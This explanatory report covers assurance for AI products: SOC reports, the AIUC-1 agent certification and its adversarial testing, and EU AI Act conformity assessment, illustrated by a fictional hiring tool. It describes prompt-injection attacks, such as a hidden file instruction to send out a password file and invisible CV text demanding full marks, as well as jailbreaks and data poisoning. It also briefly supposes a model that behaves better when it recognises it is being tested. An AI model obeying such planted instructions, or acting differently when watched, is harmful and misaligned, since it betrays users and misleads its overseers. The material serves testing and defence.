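A Type 2 report covers a past period. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announced reports on 188 services for the twelve months to 31 March 2026. A customer reading them in December would have no findings from the auditor on the previous eight months. Suppliers often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which their managers state, without new testing, that nothing important has changed. GitHub's archived trust page offers one for December 2025.

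Next, the customer separates the controls the platform operates from those the customer must operate. The report lists complementary user entity controls, which the supplier assumed its customers would operate when it designed its own controls. Common examples are removing the accounts of people who leave, choosing who gets administrator rights and reviewing activity logs. Many security measures need work from both sides. For example, a cloud provider may supply encryption, while the customer has to switch it on and manage the keys.

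These assumptions limit the supplier's promise. The British cloud company ANS (2025) asserts in its Type 2 report that its controls worked from August 2024 to July 2025, but only "if" its customers' and subcontractors' complementary controls also worked. If a customer leaves a former employee's account open and someone uses it to steal data, the theft doesn't contradict the report. The customer should therefore assign each item on the list to a named person and keep evidence that they do it.

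SOC reports call a supplier's subcontractors subservice organisations, and Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* describes two ways of handling them. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's relevant controls. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* adds that the opinion then covers both companies. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves out the subcontractor's controls, but the supplier must still describe what the subcontractor does and which kinds of controls it expects the subcontractor to have.

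A carve-out is reasonable when the subcontractor has its own report, since a large cloud provider is unlikely to open its data centres to every customer's auditors. The reader then has to obtain that second report, check that it covers the right service and period, and see whether it carves out anyone else. For an AI product, the chain can run from the application to a coding agent, then to a cloud provider and a model developer, so someone who reads only the first report could miss the model entirely.

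The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells customers to check these reports for gaps that matter to their own use and to raise them with the provider. Finding those gaps is the hardest step, because an auditor who examined the platform for thousands of customers could not know what each would build.

### A hiring tool built on certified services

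Suppose Marrowby, a fictional recruitment firm, wants software that ranks job applicants. Its two developers use Lintwhistle's coding agent to write it. The agent sends their instructions and code to a language model hosted by Osterfield, a fictional cloud provider. The finished tool also runs on Osterfield and sends every CV to a hosted model that returns a score out of 100.

Marrowby therefore depends on Osterfield in two ways. It is a direct customer for the finished tool, with its own account and settings. For the coding agent, Osterfield is Lintwhistle's subcontractor, and Marrowby has no control over how Lintwhistle set up its Osterfield account.

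The two suppliers hold seven credentials between them.

| Credential | What it covers for Marrowby | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Osterfield, SOC 2 Type 2 on security, availability and confidentiality | Data centres, staff access and the separation of customers' data over the past year | Marrowby's own settings; the model's scores |
| Osterfield, ISO/IEC 27001 | How Osterfield manages security risks | The results of individual tests |
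| Osterfield, FedRAMP | The government edition of the cloud | The commercial edition, which Marrowby uses |
| Osterfield, HITRUST ai2 | Security of the model service | Fairness and transparency |
| Lintwhistle, SOC 2 Type 2 on security | How Lintwhistle protects the code and instructions that Marrowby sends | Osterfield, which the report carves out; the quality of the code |
| Lintwhistle, ISO/IEC 42001 | How Lintwhistle manages the agent's risks | The tool that Marrowby builds |
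| Lintwhistle, STAR for AI Level 2 | Lintwhistle's AI security controls | Marrowby's controls |

Marrowby can rely on Osterfield to guard the buildings, repair the servers and keep other customers away from the CVs. Marrowby itself has to make the CV storage private, decide which recruiters can open it, remove their accounts when they leave and keep logs. It also needs to confirm that Osterfield's reports cover the model service as well as the computers it runs on.

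Even if everyone does all of this, the agent could still write an insecure search page that lets any applicant read another applicant's CV by changing a number in the web address. Osterfield's isolation would still work, but it wouldn't block the request, which would come from Marrowby's own software with Marrowby's permission. Lintwhistle's SOC 2 auditor examined how the company protects and changes its own systems, not the programs its customers ask for. An auditor can test an agent by having it write code, but Marrowby would still need to review this page before putting it online.

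Responsibility is less clear for an attack through the CV. An applicant could add a line in white text, invisible to a recruiter, that instructs the model to award full marks. The HITRUST and STAR assessments deal with AI security, so they may give Marrowby some assurance about its suppliers' defences against manipulation. But Marrowby wrote the instructions that accompany each CV, and it decides whether a high score alone is enough for an interview. It could seek a HITRUST certificate for the finished tool, and an assessor would then examine more of that design.

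None of these schemes would test for biased ranking. If 250 women and 250 men with similar qualifications applied for a job, the tool might shortlist 50 of the women and 75 of the men, or 20% against 30%, even though every server stayed up and nobody stole any data. If Marrowby had its own SOC 2 report covering processing integrity, the auditor might confirm that the tool scored every CV once and saved each score under the right name, but not that the scores were fair. Lintwhistle's impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 might mention hiring as a possible use of its agent, but Lintwhistle has never seen Marrowby's applicants.

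In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Robert Seamans of New York University uses résumé-screening software as his example of what a future profession of "AI auditors" could examine. According to the article, AI developers rarely let outsiders check their software for harmful bias. That makes it hard to find out why the model prefers some CVs. Marrowby can still measure differences in who gets shortlisted without anyone's permission, because it has the applications and the shortlists. It could also submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or a career break and compare the scores, ideally before the tool ranks real applicants.

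## Testing the product by attacking it

Lintwhistle's credentials rest mainly on documents, records and interviews. Marrowby can learn from them how the company runs its coding agent, but very little about what the agent does when someone tries to trick it. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, adds adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a product fail, leak data or act harmfully.

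The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser describes its pitch as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". In October 2026 the AICPA, which publishes the SOC 2 criteria, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

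### What the standard covers

AIUC-1 has six areas, each with its own letter.

| Area | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | Leaks of customer data; training on users' information without permission |
| B. Security | Attacks on the agent; filtering of hostile inputs |
| C. Safety | Harmful outputs, and the company's own list of the risks it tests for |
| D. Reliability | Fabricated answers; misuse of connected tools |
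| E. Accountability | Plans for failures; approval of changes |
| F. Society | Harm to people outside the company and its customers, such as help with cyberattacks |

Lovable (2026), a company whose coding agent builds apps from a user's description, counted 51 requirements in AIUC-1 in July 2026. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 for the January release. On 15 July, AIUC added requirements for coding agents on leaked credentials (A008) and insecure generated code (B010), which would account for the increase. AIUC planned another revision for 15 October, so a buyer should ask which release an auditor used.

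LatticeFlow calls its 49 items controls, but AIUC's numbering separates requirements from controls, and a requirement can contain several controls. Requirement D003, for example, covers the tools an agent may use. Its controls include checking that the agent has permission for each tool (D003.1), limiting the number or value of transactions (D003.2) and keeping records of tool use (D003.3). Human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) is an optional supplement.

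### The auditor and the tester

An outside auditor and AIUC both examine the product. The auditor checks the controls by looking at policies, settings and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate, according to the *Response to Consultation* it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. After certification, AIUC tests the product at least every three months and the auditor returns once a year.

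The first certificate doesn't take long. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the certified vendor Fin, cites two estimates from AIUC's own website: four to eight weeks and five to ten weeks. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) adds that AIUC's team helps companies find and fix gaps before the audit.

AIUC also decides which firms may audit. Schellman was the first firm it accredited, and Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, by contrast, are normally accredited by a body that neither wrote the standard nor issues the certificates.

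An AIUC-1 certificate covers a specific AI system or product, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), and the vendor chooses which one. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and that vendors can also choose which tools, data flows and settings to include. Lintwhistle could therefore submit its agent with the plug-in marketplace switched off, and the tests wouldn't show how the agent behaves with plug-ins.

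AIUC seems to agree that these details matter. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, it recommended that a bank's assessment of an AI agent record the model version, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and points at which a person must approve an action. A buyer could reasonably ask for the same list for any certified product.

### What the testers try

The main attacks are easiest to follow on a single product. The table applies them to Lintwhistle's coding agent, with invented details.

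| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hides an instruction in a project's help file, telling the agent to send the customer's password file to an outside address | The agent sends the file |
| Data leakage | Asks for a summary of customer complaints for publication | The summary includes a customer's phone number |
| Unsafe tool call | Asks the agent to tidy a test database when it also has access to the live one | The agent deletes live records |
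| Fabricated answer | Asks for code that uses an obscure file format | The agent recommends a software package that doesn't exist |

According to *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*, an unofficial guide by Open Cybersecurity, B001 is one of the standard's security requirements. It calls for attacks every three months using prompt injection, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and data poisoning (planting misleading material in the data a system learns from or consults).

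Agents can leak data even when no one is attacking them. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) tested agents for data leakage with its Korean counterpart and gives three reasons why agents have difficulty handling sensitive data. Connected tools return information in formats that may not have appeared in the model's training data. Agents often have access to more data than a task needs, so that they can search for the relevant part. They also exchange several messages with the user during a task, which creates more opportunities for a leak.

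The tests of tool use best show how the auditor's and tester's work fit together. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor checks the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools and limit its transactions, and the tester then tries to make the agent break those limits. Only the attack would show that the refund can go through even when the settings look right. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of requirement D004 from the spring 2026 release, lists three things to attempt: unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions outside the agent's remit.

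A separate requirement, D002, covers fabricated answers, usually called hallucinations. In a coding agent, these can turn into security problems. If an agent keeps recommending a package that doesn't exist, a criminal can publish malware under that name and wait for someone to install it.

### How testers score the results

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. For tool use, the tester can usually read the result from the logs, which show, for example, whether the agent deleted live records. AIUC advises banks to rely on such logs and to treat a model's account of its own reasoning as unverified, since it may not match the steps the model took. Fabricated answers are harder to score because someone has to know the right answer.

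Singapore AISI recommends scoring capability and safety separately. Suppose testers give an agent 200 tasks that involve customer records. It completes 180 of them, but in 12 of those it also sends a customer's address to someone with no right to see it. If the testers reported only the 90% completion rate, those 12 tasks would count as successes despite the leaks.

The severity of each failure also matters. One leaked password for a live database could do more damage than 50 invented package names, but a plain success rate would count the password as one failure and the names as 50.

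Neither testing requirement sets a maximum failure rate. For both D004 and D002, *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools lists the typical evidence as a report with the risks tested, the methods, the findings and a timetable for fixing problems. Two certified agents could in principle have quite different failure rates, and a buyer would have to compare the reports to find out.

Published counts of test scenarios don't help much with that comparison. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent, mentions more than a thousand. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, mentions thousands, drawn from real incidents. Readers can't tell from either number how many scenarios the agent failed at first, or how much the scenarios differ.

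Testing also covers only part of the standard. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society, and advises buyers to look at the specific tests behind those two areas.

### Coding agents and the Lovable case

A coding agent can pass every test in the table and still write unsafe software. The July requirements address two common ways this happens.

A008 concerns leaked credentials, such as passwords and the digital keys that let one program use another. Programmers sometimes write a key directly into their code, which lets anyone who can read the code use the key. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-generated code* reports that the security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new credentials in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year. That total includes code written without AI. Endor Labs also cites a smaller count, from the security company Lakera,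 that is more specific to coding agents. Among about 46,500 published software packages, 428 contained a local settings file for Claude Code, and 33 of those files (about one in 13) held credentials.

B010 concerns insecure generated code. The test prompts matter a lot, since a request to "write secure code" may produce safer results than most users would get. IOActive's *The Security Gap in AI Generated Code* (2026) therefore studied how often code is vulnerable when developers ask for it in ordinary language without mentioning security. The search page that exposed applicants' CVs to one another came from a request of this kind. A useful test under B010 would ask for many such pages and try to read another person's data through each one.

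AIUC certified Lovable to its AIUC-1 standard on 22 July 2026. Lovable says it is the first coding agent platform to earn the certificate, which it says covers subjects including secrets management and secure defaults for generated code. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, writes that an accredited auditor reviewed 75 risks and all 51 requirements. By late August, the coding tool Cursor also listed AIUC-1 on its security page, according to a copy archived by ConductAtlas.

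Lovable received the certificate a week after the release with the new coding requirements. Certification normally takes at least four weeks, so much of the work probably began before AIUC published the final text. That isn't improper, since companies often help try out a new standard, but it makes the results for A008 and B010 the first thing to request from Lovable. Lovable also had a close relationship with the certifier. Two months earlier, they had jointly written Lovable's *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), an article about the risks of coding agents.

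Lovable tells its customers that the certification covers the platform and not the apps they build. Even if the platform did well under B010, customers would still need to check their own apps. If an agent writes a correct access check 99 times out of 100, an app with 200 checks would have about two that let the wrong person in. According to The Next Web's *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's*, 80% of the people who build on Lovable have no technical background, so few of them would find the faulty checks by reading the code.

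Lovable announced a partial remedy at the same time. Every published app now gets a security page that shows which protections are live, using information taken directly from the app. The Next Web says that none of this makes the code better, only easier to sell. That may understate the certificate's effect, because a platform that had to change its defaults to pass would produce safer code. Test results from before and after the audit would show whether the code improved.

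### What a clean result means

If testers attack Lintwhistle's agent 5,000 times and it never fails, its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up in the tests.

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one attempt. The chance that it survives one attempt is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it survives all 5,000 is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

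(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three", gives almost the same answer (3/5,000 = 0.06%). If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would come out clean, so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 0.06%.

A rate of 0.06% would mean 600 failures in a million attempts. The next table shows how slowly the limit falls as testers add trials.

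| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure in the 5,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.095%, or 950 in a million. Dividing the trials among several kinds of attack also weakens the result for each kind. With ten kinds and 500 trials each, the limit on the failure rate for prompt injection, for example, would be 0.6% even with no failures.

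Independence is a strong assumption, because testers often write a few dozen attacks and have software produce variations of each. If 5,000 attempts are really 50 attacks with 100 rewordings each, and the agent treats every rewording alike, the testers have only 50 independent results. The limit is then about 6%, a hundred times higher. Before looking at the total, a buyer should ask how many different attacks the testers used.

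The limit also applies only to attempts that resemble the tests. Most of Marrowby's requests to the agent are ordinary ones from two developers who mean no harm, so failures of this kind are probably rarer in daily use than in the tests. A determined attacker might cause them more often.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation treats attacks as random draws from a fixed collection, but a real attacker studies the agent's responses and adjusts the next attempt. The attacker can also keep trying. If the agent fails 0.06% of the time, an attacker who automates the attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,150 attempts and a 95% chance in 5,000.

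A successful attacker can then use the same method again. Suppose only one hidden instruction in ten million defeats Lintwhistle's agent. Testers who try 5,000 at random have a one-in-2,000 chance of finding it. An attacker who works towards it step by step may get there much sooner, and from then on the agent could fail on every attempt. The 0.06% was a fair estimate for the testers' collection of attacks, but it is no guide to this attacker's success. (The estimate would also fail if the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual.)

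Prediction Guard's *Tool call poisoning vs prompt injection* cites research on agents that supports this worry. In one study, AutoDojo, attacks got past the filters 28% of the time overall and 64% on one class of task. Another, Agent Security Bench, found an average success rate of 84.3% for the most effective attacks. Prediction Guard sells AI security products, so it has a reason to stress the weakness of filters. The figures also come from research tests, not from certified products, and don't show how often AIUC's testers would succeed.

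A skilled team could also spend two weeks attacking one agent, adapting its attacks after each refusal, and report how long it took to break in. This would be closer to a real attack than 5,000 prepared prompts, but it wouldn't produce a neat percentage. If the team failed, the buyer would know only that these people, with this much time and access, did not find a way in. Adding new attacks to each quarterly test also helps, since a method unknown at one test may be common by the next.

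Limiting what an agent can do may protect against the most serious failures better than passing any number of tests. If Lintwhistle's agent has no permission to send files outside the company, an attacker can't make it do so, however cleverly they word the request. An auditor can check that limit in the system's settings. The tool restrictions in D003 are therefore at least as important as the attacks in D004, though vendors give them less attention in their announcements.

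### The company that certifies and insures

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks and issues the certificates, roles that other schemes usually separate. It also sells the insurance that certification makes available for AI agents. According to The Next Web, customers who use a certified agent are covered through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for the failures that the standard aims to prevent.

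Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Each certificate brings AIUC another potential insurance client, so strict testing could lose it business. AIUC also tests products that its own staff helped prepare for the audit, which adds to the problem. Zeltser compares AIUC with credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate. That arrangement was one reason some ratings were too high before the 2008 financial crisis. Vendors also choose their own auditor, a weakness AIUC-1 shares with most certification schemes.

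AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The Next Web finds this more concrete than a voluntary code of conduct, since someone has to be willing to lose money if the controls fail. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, goes further and argues that "the premium becomes the audit". He thinks an insurer that puts a price on data leaks and fabricated answers will discipline companies faster than any framework document.

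The reply is convincing if AIUC pays a large enough share of the claims. Suppose certifying and insuring a doubtful agent would earn AIUC $50,000, but the agent's weaknesses add a 5% chance of a $2 million claim, an expected loss of $100,000. AIUC would do better to turn the agent away if it had to pay the whole claim. But if it paid a tenth and the insurers at Lloyd's paid the rest, its expected loss would be only $10,000, and certifying the agent would be profitable.

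The insurers at Lloyd's would then have the stronger reason to check AIUC's testing, and they could refuse to renew the arrangement if claims mounted. This is a real check, but it works slowly because claims may arrive long after certification. Insurers also have few past losses to use in setting prices for a new line of business.

Insurers can also protect themselves without making the product safer, by limiting the payout, raising the premium or excluding the most likely kinds of loss. Neely advises company directors to ask what the insurer excluded, and the answer may be more informative than the certificate. If a policy for a coding agent doesn't cover insecure generated code, the insurer had doubts about B010. Even a generous policy might not help everyone harmed by a failure. If Marrowby's applicants lost control of their personal data, a payment to Marrowby would not get it back.

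In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and states that neither certification nor assurance guarantees safety. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", and asks that any assurance scheme be open about its testing methods, limitations and conflicts of interest.

The simplest way to reduce the conflict would be for another organisation to run the attacks, or at least repeat a sample of them. Requirement D004 already calls for outside experts and records of their independence. AIUC is independent of the vendor, but it has a financial interest in the outcome. A buyer with doubts can ask for the full test report, including the attacks that succeeded before the vendor fixed the problem, and have its own security team retry a few of those attacks.

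### Singapore and IEEE

Singapore has tried testing that doesn't lead to a certificate. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired organisations deploying generative AI with specialist testing firms, and each pair worked out what to test for that particular use. A sandbox, a supervised programme for trying out methods, opened later that year to continue the work.

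The organisers have no certificate to sell, so they have less reason to go easy on a product, and participants can be more open about failures. But buyers get no standard statement to compare. Two hospitals that test similar chatbots may choose different questions and different measures of success. The approach is well suited to finding out how to test. AIUC-1 still faces that problem too, since its testing requirements don't set a pass mark.

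CertifAIEd, a programme from the engineers' association IEEE, does award certificates for the ethics of AI systems. Trained assessors examine the supplier's evidence against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. Marrowby's hiring tool would benefit from both kinds of examination. An assessor using the IEEE criteria would ask how Marrowby measures and corrects differences in its shortlisting of women and men. An AIUC-style tester would submit a CV with an invisible instruction to award full marks, and check the score.

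## Legal conformity assessment in the European Union

No law requires Marrowby to undergo either examination. If it sold its hiring tool to employers in Dublin, however, the EU's AI Act would require a conformity assessment, because the tool ranks job applicants. The Act defines this assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the requirements for high-risk AI, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 and would cover Marrowby even if its office were outside the EU, for example in Leeds.

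Marrowby would carry out the assessment itself, however. For most of the uses it lists, the Act does not require an outside assessor.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* how a system is classified as high-risk. Many systems are high-risk because they are used in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education and employment. A system used in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs to a common format might qualify for this exemption. Marrowby's tool would not, because it gives each applicant a score that affects who gets an interview.

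Other systems qualify through product safety law. The AI must be a safety component of a product that certain EU laws regulate, such as a lift or a medical device, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside assessment of the product.

Regulation 2026/1744, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to its recitals, the old definition risked covering too many systems (Official Journal of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Software that only makes a lift more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

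Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argue that this reliance on product law neglects the risks specific to AI. If a product law lets manufacturers check their own products because those products rarely injure anyone, the AI inside them is not classed as high-risk under this route, even if the AI is the most dangerous part.

### Who carries out the assessment

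Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. Article 43 determines whether the provider may assess the system alone or must use a notified body designated by a member state.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and education | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
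| Any other biometric system | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires |
| AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery, in Section B of Annex I | Nobody under Article 43; the product's own law applies |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Biometric providers can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body only if they apply such standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Under the legal text reproduced in *Article 43 conformity assessment*, if the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part. When a system for police, immigration or asylum authorities requires assessment by a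 notified body, a public market surveillance authority acts as that body.

The Act's recitals explain why lawmakers left assessment of the other listed uses to providers. Professional certifiers had experience in product safety, but hiring and school admissions systems pose different kinds of risk, so lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least for an initial phase. That description of certifiers' experience was fair in 2024. But an applicant whom Marrowby's tool rejects has no guarantee that anyone other than its seller assessed the tool before it went on sale.

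The product route, by contrast, often involves an outside assessor, but the procedure may suit the product better than the AI. Most of the product laws draw on eight standard procedures, which EU lawmakers label A to H and also use for goods such as toys and pressure vessels. Jacobs and colleagues question whether several of them can assess AI properly. With a procedure that relies on examining a specimen, for example, an assessor can learn a good deal about a helmet but less about software that behaves differently with each user's data.

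### What the assessor examines

The assessment checks whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The article on data may be the hardest for Marrowby to meet. It requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. Marrowby would have to investigate why its tool shortlists women less often than men. The Act allows it to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, if it cannot find the bias any other way and deletes the data afterwards. But the Act sets no maximum difference in shortlisting rates. Marrowby has to decide what difference it can justify, much as a company chooses its own acceptable risks under ISO/IEC 42001.

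Under the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI, Marrowby checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 and uses the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the other requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. No outsider has to approve the result. An authority can ask for the documents later and impose a fine. For a small company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower.

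A notified body goes further under the Annex VII procedure. It audits the quality management system, examines the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the data the provider used for training and testing. If the provider's tests are unconvincing, the notified body runs its own. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

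The amended Article 43 also applies many of these steps to the assessment of regulated products. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the assessment must cover both the AI and the quality management system.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which software can display digitally. The Act defines the marking as the provider's indication that the system conforms to the requirements for high-risk AI and to any other EU law that provides for the marking. On Marrowby's tool, the marking would therefore be based on what ISO and IEC call a declaration. A face-recognition system that has passed a notified body's assessment carries the same marking, followed by that body's identification number. A buyer who sees no number should assume that nobody outside the company has assessed the system.

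Other companies in the supply chain check the provider's paperwork but don't have to repeat the assessment. A provider based outside the EU needs an authorised representative in the EU, who verifies that the declaration of conformity and technical documentation exist and keeps them for ten years. An importer checks that the provider has followed the right conformity assessment procedure, and a distributor checks for the CE marking.

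### Where a platform stands

Lintwhistle's coding agent does not become high-risk because Marrowby used it to write a high-risk tool. Under Annex III, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Lintwhistle sells its agent for writing software, and Annex III does not list that use. The same applies to a general-purpose language model, even though someone could use it to score CVs. But if Lintwhistle advertised the agent as a quick way to rank job applicants, the advertisement would help define the agent's intended purpose.

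Marrowby is the provider of the hiring tool because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. It cannot pass that role to Lintwhistle by pointing out that the agent wrote the code.

Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of someone else's system by repurposing, rebranding or modifying it. If an employer in Dublin connects an ordinary office chatbot to its inbox and has it score job applicants, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. A reseller that puts its own brand on Marrowby's tool also becomes the provider, as does a customer that substantially modifies it. A substantial modification is, broadly, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

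The chatbot's maker is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the employer. Regulation 2026/1744 specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The maker can still protect its trade secrets. It can also avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's terms of use contain such a clause, the Dublin employer could be left without this help, whatever certificates the maker has on its website.

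Under another paragraph of the same article, a company whose model, tool or service a provider uses or integrates in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information, access and assistance it will give. Marrowby needs such an agreement with the supplier of the model that scores the CVs. Marrowby didn't train that model, so it cannot describe the training data without help, and the supplier's SOC 2 report would not provide that information.

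It is less clear whether Lintwhistle owes Marrowby an agreement. Its agent wrote the tool but does not run inside it, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether Marrowby "used" the agent in the system. It would help Marrowby to settle this before it starts building. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except those that publish general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also let authorities impose fines for breaches of these duties, so a platform now has more reason to answer a customer's questions.

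### EN 18286 and the missing standards

Lintwhistle's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help Marrowby fill in its documentation, but only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, draft these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then compares each standard with the Act and cites it in the Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

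The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for providers of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* names no other article and leaves risk management, cybersecurity and logging to the wider set of standards. A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 for anything beyond Article 17 should first check the decision and the standard's own table of the legal requirements it covers.

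If Marrowby follows EN 18286, an authority will presume that it has an adequate quality management system. The presumption would not extend to whether the hiring tool is accurate or its data are free of unlawful bias, which Articles 10 and 15 cover. EN 18286 matches the law's requirements more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it has the same limits as other process standards. The same announcement's claim that "this standard changes everything" therefore overstates its effect.

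Applying a standard for Article 17, which covers quality management, does not yet help a face-recognition company avoid a notified body. Biometric providers can choose to assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards for Articles 8 to 15, but Article 17 is in a different section of the Act. Until those standards are available or the Commission issues specifications to replace them, every biometric provider needs an outside assessment.

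Most of the standards are well behind schedule. In May 2023, the Commission asked for them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and the Commission set another. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Both dates have passed, and according to the Parliament's note, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard in October 2026.

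A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, gives a larger figure of 18 published standards from the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, with 35 in development. The 18 include a technical report on environmental sustainability and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, so the total is a poor measure of progress on the AI Act. The risk management standard, which Marrowby would probably want first, is still a draft.

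In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group can work faster, but fewer people see how it settles disputed points. These decisions matter to the public because a technical committee's choice of test may in practice decide how much bias a product can legally have. The European Ombudsman raised concerns about openness with the Commission on 27 November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

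### What the 2026 amendments changed

The late standards were one reason for Regulation 2026/1744. Its recitals also mention delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the main dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to Annex III systems, including hiring tools (previously 2 August 2026) |
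| 28 January 2028 | Existing notified bodies for Section A products must have applied for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities must comply even if they were on sale before the rules applied |

Most other systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Marrowby therefore has an incentive to launch before December 2027, although its customers may ask for the assessment anyway.

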